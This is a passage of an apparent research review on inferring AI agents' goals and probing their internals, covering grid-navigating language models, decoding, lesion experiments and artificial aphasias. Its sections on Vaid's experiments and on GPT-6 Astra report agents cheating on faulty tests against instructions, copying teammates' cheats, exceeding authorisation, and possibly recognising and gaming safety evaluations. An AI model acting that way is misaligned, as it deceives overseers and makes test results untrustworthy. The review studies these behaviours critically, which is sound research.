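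A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's inaccurate internal map. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the non-optimal moves were optimal on the decoded map, and concluded that many failures come from poor maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but any wrong map will make some wrong moves look right, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. Averaged over grid sizes, the model's moves fitted the decoded map less well than the real grid (82.5% against 86.9%), which the researchers attributed to the blur.

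They also copied activations between runs in which the agent or the goal was in different places. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, whereas copying all layers always did. The decoders found information about the map, but these results do not show that the model relies on it at the places where they read it.

### The same decisions in a different story

The model was attracted to a key even when it was useless, which suggests that an object's name can matter as well as what it does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested the influence of such associations by changing only the story of a game and keeping its structure fixed. The player investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. Each game has four stages, and at each turn the player can read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Llama-3.1-70B,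 GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played all three games, for a total of 1,890 sessions. Prompts gave the models one of ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "social".

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. All three models talked most in the outbreak story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the theft story. Wang and colleagues then replaced the action names with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA. The pattern in GPT-4o did not weaken, and its share of talking in the outbreak story rose from 31% to 52%. The names therefore did not cause the pattern, although this check covered only 21 sessions. The researchers also correctly predicted that a fourth story, set in a kitchen, would produce more talking than the average of the other three (21% against 18%).

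Wang and colleagues think the models were not simply adapting to each game, because in two of the three stories the favoured action was correlated with failure in two of the three models. However, this correlation could arise because an agent that is already struggling talks or tests more. The games also differ slightly, but having five characters in the computer story and seven in the others can hardly explain why talking made up 6% of actions in the computer story and 29% in the outbreak. Reading was correlated with success in the computer story, though, so the options may not have been equally valuable in all three games, even though the menus were the same.

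Anyone trying to infer a goal therefore needs to keep the story the same while changing the facts relevant to that goal, and to check whether a result from one story holds in another.

### What an agent's teammates do

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design, predictions and analysis fixed before data collection. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write special answers for them, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Passing the tests and following the rules therefore required different actions, whereas in ordinary programming they usually require the same ones.

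When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied what the agents saw. The results in the table come from several experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

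| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 6% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat without a label | 64% |
| A cheat without a label, and a teammate's warning | 21% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An accepted cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
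| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Vaid prefers the explanation that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. But agents can also learn a method from the record, because it contains code that passes when every honest solution fails. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. In another experiment, showing lone agents an anonymous cheat raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had passed made no difference. Both explanations are probably partly right.

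Because Vaid decided which agents saw what, the differences are good evidence of cause and effect. Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which cheating appeared to spread through a message board, but agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The findings did not hold for every model or problem, and 16,129 of Vaid's 20,111 agents were runs of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On one programming problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

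### What behaviour leaves undecided

Poor ability can look like the absence of a goal. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which the model could see only nearby squares until it explored further. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that neither model was heading for the goal. But their written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with earlier moves, which suggested poor ability instead. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal.

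Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing two kinds of explanation for a path $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some goal from a list, and the other as a "device" that follows a fixed rule from observation to action. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

In a simple grid, this calculation gave 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the wrong place and 0.07 for paths that wandered until they hit a memorised route. However, the researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

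Even a skilled agent's goal may remain uncertain. Langosco and colleagues summarise two reasons for this, which Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished in 2016. Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. Other differences would affect behaviour, but only in situations that nobody has tested. An experimenter can in principle remove this second kind of uncertainty by designing new environments. According to Arghal and colleagues, this works only if the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the experimenter can freely choose the environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions, and their own model did not act optimally even on a fully visible map.

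An agent's actions also depend on what it expects to happen, which makes its goals harder to infer. An agent that walks away from food may not want food, or its world model may predict that this food is poisonous. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that such gaps between an agent's world model and the real environment limit what anyone can infer from its actions. One of their proofs constructs a world model that reproduces every observed interaction but assigns extreme outcomes wherever the observations don't determine them. Behavioural experiments can therefore rule out goals more easily than they can establish one. Going through the wall is strong evidence against the goal "stop at the wall", but "move right" is only one of the goals that remain possible.

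### Models that recognise a test

Current language models can sometimes tell that they are in a test, which is a problem the CoinRun agents did not pose. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when facing a difficult or impossible task. Without production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

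The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests while only pretending to be aligned. A model that always stays within bounds and one that does so only when someone seems to be grading will act the same in every test they recognise. Such tests cannot distinguish the two, just as a CoinRun level with the coin at the far right cannot distinguish an agent trying to get the coin from one trying to move right.

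Evidence suggests that this matters for Astra. The news outlet Transformer reports that references to being evaluated were much more common in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

A model can recognise a test without gaming it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term *verbalised metagaming* for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The behaviour counts as *oversight gaming* only if the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the result. Astra's perfect score may therefore be genuine, and mentions of grading alone would not show that the model was scheming.

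Researchers could compare runs where a model mentions the test with runs where it does not, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model failed to notice the test. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and Transformer points out that the true rate of test recognition may be higher than the reasoning suggests. More realistic tasks may help. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. That is a smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero, though the two tests measure different things.

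## Recording behaviour and internal activity together

The behaviour of an agent that roams a large arena for thousands of steps cannot be scored as a pass or a fail, as it can in a cup task. Researchers need a way to describe what the agent does before they can ask how its internal activity relates to that description. Biologists face the same problem with freely moving animals, and most of the methods in this section come from their work.

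### Putting numbers on free behaviour

*Occupancy entropy* measures how widely an agent spreads its time over the arena. If it spends a fraction $p_i$ of its time in cell $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of an agent's location is 0 bits if it never leaves one cell and 2 bits if it divides its time equally among four cells. In the ForageWorld arena, which has 96 by 96 cells, the maximum is about 13.2 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visits cells, so an agent that sweeps the arena once from end to end can score the same as one that keeps crossing it at random.

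Researchers divide the trajectory into phases to capture order. Simmons-Edler and colleagues measured step size and turning angle over a moving window of seven time steps, and a clustering program sorted the results into short-range, mid-range and long-range movement. They then used decision trees to find what predicted switches between these types of movement. Food level, predators, nearby cows and the error in the agent's estimate of its own position were among the main predictors. Short-range movement was concentrated around food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators.

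A second example is the simulated zebrafish larva in *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents* (Malik, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cut its swimming into one-second pieces, sorted them into five types and counted how often each type followed each other type. They sorted the pieces with k-means, which returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whether or not the behaviour falls into separate types, so the five types are partly the researchers' choice.

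Malik and colleagues also separated hunting from exploring, a firmer division because it depends on events in the arena. A hunt starts when the agent detects prey and ends when it catches or loses it. Just before a catch, each swimming movement roughly halved the angle to the prey and reduced the distance by about 15%, much as in real larvae. These results come from one agent, the best of ten that were trained.

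### How the ForageWorld agents foraged

The main ForageWorld agent has a recurrent network of 512 units. One output chooses actions and another estimates future reward. A third estimates the agent's position $p_t$ relative to its starting point, and training penalises the squared error of this estimate $\hat p_t$:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

Training lasted 3 billion steps, with a new arena for every life. In an unfamiliar arena, a trained agent first moved outwards in widening loops around its starting point. Later it took direct routes back to food patches while continuing to explore. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops to the search paths of ants and bees, but only by eye. Revisiting evidently depends on memory, since agents without a recurrent network often got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

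This strategy appeared in stages. Early in training, the agents mostly stood still near the starting point. After about 20,000 training iterations, they began to travel further, balance food and water better and make more tools. The reward curve only partly showed this change. However, the baseline settings schedule *pruning*, the removal of the network's weakest connections, at step 20,000. Pruned and unpruned agents performed about equally well, but because the pruning coincided with the sudden change, it is unclear whether practice alone produced it.

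To study how agents chose between patches, the researchers looked at the situation 50 steps before each meal. They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a patch's features $x_k$ into a probability that the agent chooses it:

$$P(\text{chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_k)}}$$

| Feature of the patch's history | Coefficient $\beta_k$ |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
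| Cows seen there | +0.531 |
| Error in the agent's position estimate there | +0.095 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 |
| Earlier meals there | −0.080 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 |
| Earlier drinks there | +0.007 (not significant) |

A coefficient of 0.531 means that each additional unit of the feature multiplies the odds of a choice by $e^{0.531}$, about 1.7. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient for length of stay is negative, which means the agent tended to choose patches where it had stayed for less time.

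Overall, the model predicts choices only weakly. Its log-likelihood of −5,019.4 over 7,978 decisions means it gave the actual outcome a probability of about 53% on average (geometric mean), compared with 50% for a coin toss. With so many decisions, even slight influences become statistically significant.

The regression also omits the distance to each patch. A recently visited patch is often close, and 50 steps before a meal the agent may already be heading there. An agent that ate at the nearest patch could therefore produce the largest coefficient in the table without comparing memories.

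### Decoding position from the network

Simmons-Edler and colleagues next asked whether the network's activity contained information about where the agent had been and where it would go. They recorded the 512 activations $h_t$ at each step and trained a linear decoder,

$$f(h_t) = A h_t + b,$$

to predict two coordinates $Y_{t+\Delta t}$ of the agent's position $\Delta t$ steps earlier or later. $A$ is a table of 2 by 512 weights, and each time offset had its own decoder. The training method, *ridge regression*, chooses the weights that minimise

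$$\sum_t \lVert Y_{t+\Delta t} - f(h_t)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, 512 weights and a constant per coordinate could generally fit 513 time steps perfectly, even if the positions were random numbers. A good fit to the training data is therefore weak evidence, and the decoder has to be tested on data it was not trained on. The researchers trained it on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the last 25%. If they had picked the test steps at random, nearly every one would have been next to an almost identical step in the training data.

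The measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions. A single prediction that is 3 cells off along one axis and 4 along the other has an error of 5 cells. The baseline was a prediction based on the agent's average displacement.

The decoders beat this baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future. The paper plots the errors as curves but doesn't give their values in cells. Accuracy improved over training, and one decoder worked across many arenas, probably because the size and orientation of the grid never changed. Decoders for position relative to the agent's own body did no better than the baseline.

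The researchers also trained agents without the position-prediction objective. Decoding of position fell to chance, and performance got worse in large arenas but not in small ones. The agents' movement patterns changed little. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that navigating a large arena depends on encoding position. That is plausible, but an additional objective can also help a network learn in other ways. The failure of a linear decoder also doesn't prove that the information was missing. In the language-model study by Arghal and colleagues, a more flexible decoder identified almost twice as many map squares as a linear one.

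### Whether the forager plans

Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that their agents show "planning-like behavior purely through emergent dynamics", without an explicit model of the world. The decoding of future positions is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an agent's present position is already a good predictor of its future one.

Suppose an agent moves one cell in a random direction at each time step. After 50 steps it is typically about $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ cells from where it was, and after 100 steps about 10. If it could be anywhere in the arena, guessing the centre would give a typical error of 39 cells. A decoder that read only the agent's present position would therefore predict its future position much better than that guess, even though the agent plans nothing. Predicting the agent's displacement is harder, but its present position still helps, because an agent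 near the edge can only move inwards or along it.

A better baseline would predict the agent's future position from its present position and recent movement. If the internal activity improved on that prediction, it would contain further information about where the agent was going. That information could still reflect a habit, such as these agents' occasional returns to the starting point.

The word "emergent" is also too strong for the position signal. The agents were explicitly trained to produce it, and linear decoders could not detect it in agents trained without that objective. A pattern of exploring and then returning to remembered places did emerge from the survival reward. That is an achievement for a network with no built-in map, but it does not demonstrate planning, which usually means comparing possible courses of action before choosing one. To demonstrate planning, researchers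 would have to find a representation of a route the agent has not yet taken and show that changing this representation changes the route, as others have done with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The virtual rodent

ForageWorld follows a method that Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, had applied to a much more complicated body. They measured laboratory rats and built a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head, touch sensors in its paws and a sense of its own posture. One network learned four tasks:

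- running along a corridor and jumping over gaps
- collecting orbs in a maze
- climbing out of a hilly bowl
- touching an orb twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart, give or take 100

The agent received no signal identifying its current task, so it had to infer the task from what it saw. The network's two main parts were the *core*, which learned to estimate future reward, and the *policy* layers, which used the core's output and sensory information to control the body.

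Merel and colleagues mapped the agent's behaviour using 60 measurements of posture and movement, and labelled regions of the map as running, rearing, jumping, climbing or spinning. Fast movements (5 to 25 cycles per second) were similar across the tasks, but slower patterns (0.3 to 5 cycles per second) differed more, which means the agent used much the same movements in different combinations.

They then compared behaviour with internal activity by *representational similarity analysis*. They sorted the moments of behaviour into 50 clusters and averaged the activity of a layer within each cluster. From these averages they made a 50-by-50 table $K$, which records how similar the layer's activity is for every pair of clusters. A second table, $L$, records how similar the behaviour itself is for the same pairs. After centring the data, one can measure the agreement between the tables by

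$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Researchers can use this method to compare a layer of 128 units with a list of joint angles, or with another layer, without matching individual units.

Activity in the policy layers reflected fast movements more strongly than activity in the core did, and it was fairly similar when the same behaviour occurred in different tasks. Activity in the core varied over 1 to 10 seconds and differed from task to task. This fits how the researchers had trained the two parts, so the analysis recovered something they already knew. Studies of real brains have no such known answers to check against, so this result is useful evidence that the method works.

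Merel and colleagues supported their recordings with interventions in two trained agents. When they held 64 units in the last policy layer at their average activity, one agent could no longer perform the spinning jump it used to reach orbs. Silencing core units left the jump intact, but the agent sometimes missed the orb. Imposing recorded activity on a policy layer sometimes triggered a spin, depending on the agent's posture.

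### Comparing the virtual rodent with real rats

The 2019 virtual rodent learned to move on its own, and its movements did not closely match a real rat's. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to copy the movements of real rats. Six cameras tracked 23 points on each animal's body while electrodes recorded from the motor cortex or from the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. The network received the rat's posture over the next fraction of a second and had to produce the joint forces that would make the simulated body follow, a calculation engineers call *inverse dynamics*.

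The researchers then tried to predict how often each of the rat's neurons fired in 20-millisecond periods. On held-out data, the network's activity predicted firing in both regions better than joint angles, speeds, forces or any other single feature of the rat's own movement, even though the network's movements deviated slightly from the rat's.

In one control, networks trained for other calculations, such as predicting the body's next state from an action, predicted the neurons less well. In another, changing the mass of the simulated body or its head made many of the networks worse at predicting neurons, which suggests that learning to control a realistic body matters.

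In an *Author Correction* (2025), Aldarondo and colleagues reported that a software error had excluded many neurons. The corrected counts are 2,654 in the striatum instead of 1,249, and 1,177 in the motor cortex instead of 843. The conclusions did not change, and the effects were similar in size.

The comparison does not establish that either region computes inverse dynamics. Aldarondo and colleagues concede that some combination of movement features should predict the neurons' activity as well as the network does, since the network calculates its activity from such features. They also note that the same neural code could support other processes, such as motor learning.

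Their network could only imitate, so it could not be compared with a rat solving a problem. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes a successor that first learns from recordings of rats, then learns new tasks from reward while still moving naturally. These tasks include foraging with rare rewards.

### Information an agent holds but does not use

A decoder shows that information is present in a network's activity, but the network may ignore it. Imagine an agent with two units, one that tracks position and one that tracks hunger, whose actions depend only on the second:

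$$\text{action} = 0 \times h_{\text{position}} + 1 \times h_{\text{hunger}}$$

A decoder could read position perfectly from the first unit, yet changing that unit would never alter what the agent does.

The ForageWorld agent could be a less extreme case. Its network has to track position because one of its outputs must report it. The output that chooses actions draws on the same 512 units but need not use the same information. Agents trained without the position objective perform worse, which suggests that the information helps, at least in large arenas. This does not show that a trained agent uses its position signal when it heads back to a patch.

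A decoder may also be accurate largely because it is flexible enough to learn the mapping itself. To check this, researchers can train a *control decoder* of the same type on arbitrary labels, such as a fixed random number for each cell of the arena. If the control decoder predicts these numbers nearly as well as the real decoder predicts position, the real decoder's accuracy reflects its flexibility more than how the network organises space. Simple linear decoders are less able to learn arbitrary labels, which is one reason to prefer them despite the information they miss.

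An untrained network provides a different control. Its weights are random, so anything a decoder can read from it comes from the inputs and the architecture. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used this control on a network that builds molecules step by step. Decoders could read chemical properties from the trained network, but they did almost as well with an untrained one. The score for drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one, and the two scores were within 0.036 of each other for every property. The decoding results therefore do not show that the network had learned chemistry. Only the trained network could build good molecules, so it had learned something that these decoders could not detect.

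Comparing trained models with untrained copies can also support the claim that a model's match to brain activity comes from training. *Reason to Play* (2026) used the activity of language models to predict brain activity in people playing video games. Trained models from the Qwen 3.5 family predicted it 6.4 to 6.9 times as well as copies with random weights, so most of the match in this case came from training.

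*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that decoding and several other methods, even some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

In ForageWorld, the agents trained without the position objective serve as a control. Linear decoding of position failed in these agents, so not every network picks up the position signal from the arena. Testing whether the main agents' actions depend on the signal would require an intervention, such as erasing it in a trained agent and checking whether the agent still finds its way back to food.

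## Removing parts one at a time

Unlike decoding, removing a part tests whether the agent uses it. If the agent forages just as well without the part, it did not need that part, at least while the rest of the network could make up for the loss. If the agent does worse, the experimenter still has to find out exactly what it lost and whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect.

### How to run a lesion experiment

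1. Choose the part. It may be a single unit, a table of weights, a whole layer or, in a transformer, an *attention head*, one of several components in a layer that each gather information from earlier words. Removing every part of the chosen size in turn guards against reporting only the lesions that fit a theory.
2. Choose what to put in the part's place: nothing, its average activity, or its activity from another situation.
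3. Choose the behaviours to score, including one that should survive. A forager whose score drops to zero may be unable to find food, to recognise it or to move at all, and the score alone does not distinguish between these.
4. Make comparison lesions, usually by removing randomly chosen parts of the same total size.
5. Repeat the measurements, in several separately trained agents if possible, and correct for the number of parts tested. Testing 100 irrelevant parts at the usual 5% threshold will produce about five false alarms.

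Suppose a lesion lowers the score by $D$, and $n$ random lesions lower it by $D_1, \dots, D_n$. A simple estimate of how often a random lesion would do at least as much damage is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : D_k \geq D\}}{n + 1}$$

where # stands for "the number of". With 19 random lesions, $p$ can't fall below 0.05, however striking the result.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, show why targeted lesions should be compared with random ones. Deleting one type of attention weight from the first 13 layers of a small language model made its answers about 90% shorter, while deleting the same number of weights at random left the length almost unchanged. But the share of answers with at least one language symptom was about the same after both lesions (80% and 83%), so whether a lesion looks specific can depend on the measure used.

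### Zero, average or borrowed activity

Let $h(x)$ be the part's normal activity when the agent receives input $x$. The three usual ways to remove the part replace this activity with

$$0, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(x_k), \qquad \text{or} \qquad h(x'),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are typical inputs and $x'$ is another input chosen at random.

If a unit's activity always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero removes both the variation, which carries information about the input, and a constant level of about 10 that other units may depend on. Setting it to its average removes only the variation. If the agent fails after zeroing but not after averaging, it needed the constant level, not the information.

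If a unit is either fully on or fully off, and the two states are equally common, replacing its activity with the average sets it to half on, a state it never normally enters. Using the unit's activity from another input avoids this, because the replacement is a value the unit actually takes. However, that value may conflict with the rest of the network, for example by signalling a wall while every other unit signals open ground. The result also depends on which input supplied the activity, so the experimenter has to average the results over many inputs.

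### The neuron that switches a forager's behaviour

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, found that one neuron in Ruppin's forager switched the whole network between two modes of behaviour. In *exploration*, the agent walks in straight lines and ignores items to its side. In *grazing*, it turns to inspect them and stays in a small area. Biologists call a neuron that controls a whole pattern of behaviour a *command neuron*.

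The researchers held the neuron permanently on or off and measured the agent's behaviour over 2,000 lives.

| | Normal | Neuron held on | Neuron held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reach the food zone | 55.7 | 53.5 | 113.8 |
| Steps to return after leaving it | 24.2 | 93.7 | 15.2 |
| Turns towards items at the side (% of opportunities) | 22.5 | 17.1 | 30.1 |

With the neuron held off (a zero lesion), the agent grazed everywhere and took twice as long to find the food. With the neuron held on, the agent found the food as quickly as usual but took almost four times as long to return once it had wandered out of the zone. Neither change affected its ability to tell food from poison, which relies on direct connections from the sensors to the outputs.

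In one agent, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also held the neurons between the sensors and the outputs at their average activity, one at a time. The score fell significantly only when they did this to the command neuron. The other neurons' combined activity helps to switch the command neuron back on after a meal, but removing parts one at a time can miss a contribution that many parts share.

The lesions also did not show what drives the command neuron. The researchers had evolved some agents with a sensor for their position and others without one, and both kinds had a command neuron that was active mainly outside the food zone. When the researchers moved the food, the agents with the sensor kept grazing in the old corner and scored almost nothing. The agents without it adapted, because eating switched their command neuron off for a few steps.

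To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the neuron with a simple rule. The rule switched it off after every meal and then, at each step, switched it back on with probability $p$ if the agent sensed a wall and $q$ if it did not. With the best values of $p$ and $q$, the agent scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in score after removing the neuron, because it shows that the proposed rule can reproduce most of the neuron's function.

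When the food zone was in the middle of the arena, foraging agents also evolved to switch between modes, but no single neuron was responsible for the switching.

### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs one task and spares another, the first task may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which lesion A impairs task X but not task Y, while lesion B impairs Y but not X. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT read every regular word and every invented word correctly, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint". Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones.

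Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern. Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource, and having more of it never makes performance worse. If lesion A leaves the patient worse at task X than lesion B does, A must have left less of the resource, so it can't leave the patient better at task Y than B does.

The argument requires comparing the patients with each other on each task. It is not enough for each patient to be better at a different task. If a patient with a mild lesion scores 90% on X and 70% on Y, and one with a severe lesion scores 20% on X and 40% on Y, each is better at a different task, but the second is worse than the first at both. Losing a single resource that both tasks use could produce this result if X is more sensitive to the loss. Bullinaria calls such cases *resource artefacts*.

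A genuine double dissociation doesn't imply that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks, though people usually conclude that it does. Plaut and Shallice (1993) showed this in *Deep Dyslexia*. They trained a network to convert the spelling of 40 words into meaning and then into pronunciation. The 20 concrete words, such as "tart", had an average of 18.2 features of meaning, and the 20 abstract words, such as "tact", had 4.7. A direct pathway led from spelling to meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units moved a roughly correct meaning towards one the network had learned.

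Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections at several places and severities, repeating each lesion 50 times. Two of the results form a double dissociation:

| Lesion | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of connections at the start of the direct pathway | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of connections from meaning to the clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

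Real patients show both patterns. One read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Yet the network has no module for either kind of word, and both kinds pass through both pathways. Concrete words, which have many features, rely more on the clean-up loop, while abstract words rely more on the direct pathway. Mild and moderate damage to the loop made no reliable difference between the two kinds of word. The network read abstract words better than concrete ones only when the damage was severe.

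This weakens the inference but doesn't invalidate it. The lesions correctly showed that the two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word, but they cannot establish that each pathway is dedicated to one kind. Bullinaria regards the dispute as mostly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules". The cognitive scientist Nick Chater is more sceptical, and concludes that double dissociation is not reliable as a general principle for uncovering cognitive structure, so each case needs support from other evidence.

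The forager is an even simpler cautionary example, because two changes to the same neuron produced a crossed pattern of impairments. Holding its command neuron off impaired finding the food zone but not returning to it, and holding the neuron on impaired returning but not finding.

Chance can also produce crossed deficits. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), argue that apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are just the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose lesions affect two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 23 will leave the first task's score more than 20 points above the second's, and about 23 will do the reverse. If someone reported only one lesion from each tail, the pair would look like a convincing double dissociation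 even though the differences arose by chance. Plaut and Shallice avoided this problem by averaging over repeated lesions.

Small networks are especially prone to showing double dissociations by accident, because a single unit can account for much of the output. Bullinaria found that these apparent dissociations disappeared as networks with one mechanism grew larger. The larger networks still tended to lose last what they had learned first, so an experimenter should also check that the agent had learned both tasks equally well before the lesion.

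### Artificial aphasias

*Aphasia* is a loss of language ability after brain damage, most often a stroke. Roll and colleagues lesioned five language models, each with about one billion weights, to see whether they would show the same symptoms. The models were Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, each with and without extra training to follow instructions, and an instruction-trained Gemma 3.

Each lesion damaged one of seven weight matrices (tables of weights) in one layer. Four of them belong to attention. The *query* and *key* matrices determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the *value* and *output* matrices determine what information it takes from them. The other three, *gate*, *up* and *down*, belong to the feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. The researchers multiplied the chosen matrix $W$, entry by entry, by a random mask $M$:

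$$\widetilde W_{ij} = W_{ij} M_{ij}, \qquad P(M_{ij} = 0) = s$$

The severity $s$ was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the mildest lesions set about a quarter of the weights to zero and the most severe deleted the whole matrix.

The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a happy childhood memory, repeat the word "catastrophe" or say whether people cut grass with an axe. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each answer for 21 symptoms. This produced 112,426 scored outputs, and the main comparisons use the 44,527 that remained after removing duplicates.

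Feed-forward lesions did slightly more damage than attention lesions, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers compared with 56.8%. They also produced more answers that were unclear, off topic, repetitive or made up of stock phrases. According to Roll and colleagues, attention lesions had relatively more effect on fluency and on the form of words.

To measure the overall difference, the researchers took the rate $f_k$ of each symptom after feed-forward lesions and the rate $a_k$ after attention lesions, and calculated

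$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{21} (f_k - a_k)^2}$$

The distance between feed-forward and attention lesions was 3.73 percentage points, about as large as the effect of moving from one severity to the next, and it rose to 8.05 when the lesions deleted whole matrices. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention gave the largest distance. This is good evidence that the distinction matters, but the difference is too small to diagnose individual lesions. A program that used one lesion's symptoms to predict which type of matrix the researchers had damaged was right about 55% of the time in models it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

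The descriptions of the two profiles are less well supported. Of the eight largest differences, only those in unclear meaning and false starts survived correction for multiple tests. False starts are a symptom of poor fluency, yet they were more common after feed-forward lesions, which doesn't fit the researchers' summary. When a different language model rescored a sample of outputs, the difference between key and feed-forward lesions was similar in size but largely in other symptoms.

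Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results. This is a weak check, because the average was so close to zero that the two lesions were almost identical. Using a separate average for each row or column of the matrix gave a much less similar pattern.

### Depth, size and the comparison with patients

Lesions in early layers did the most damage, and lesions more than about 70% of the way through the network did almost none. Missing function words and oversimplified sentences were most common after damage to the first layers, and unclear meaning after damage to the first half. Malformed words and halting speech peaked around 60% of the way through. Roll and colleagues suggest that the later layers may deal more with producing the text than with its content. But the comparison scales each symptom to its own range, and symptoms involving the form of words occurred at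 an average rate of only 0.2%, so their peak is based on few cases.

Lesions in single layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, produced no detectable symptoms. Removing a quarter of the gate weights in several layers at once caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, while the same damage to the key weights caused them in 2%. The larger model evidently still depended on its gate matrices, but could do without any one of those tested.

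For comparison, the researchers scored 6,000 human responses from the AphasiaBank database in the same way. They used 1,000 responses from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

| Symptom | Human responses | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
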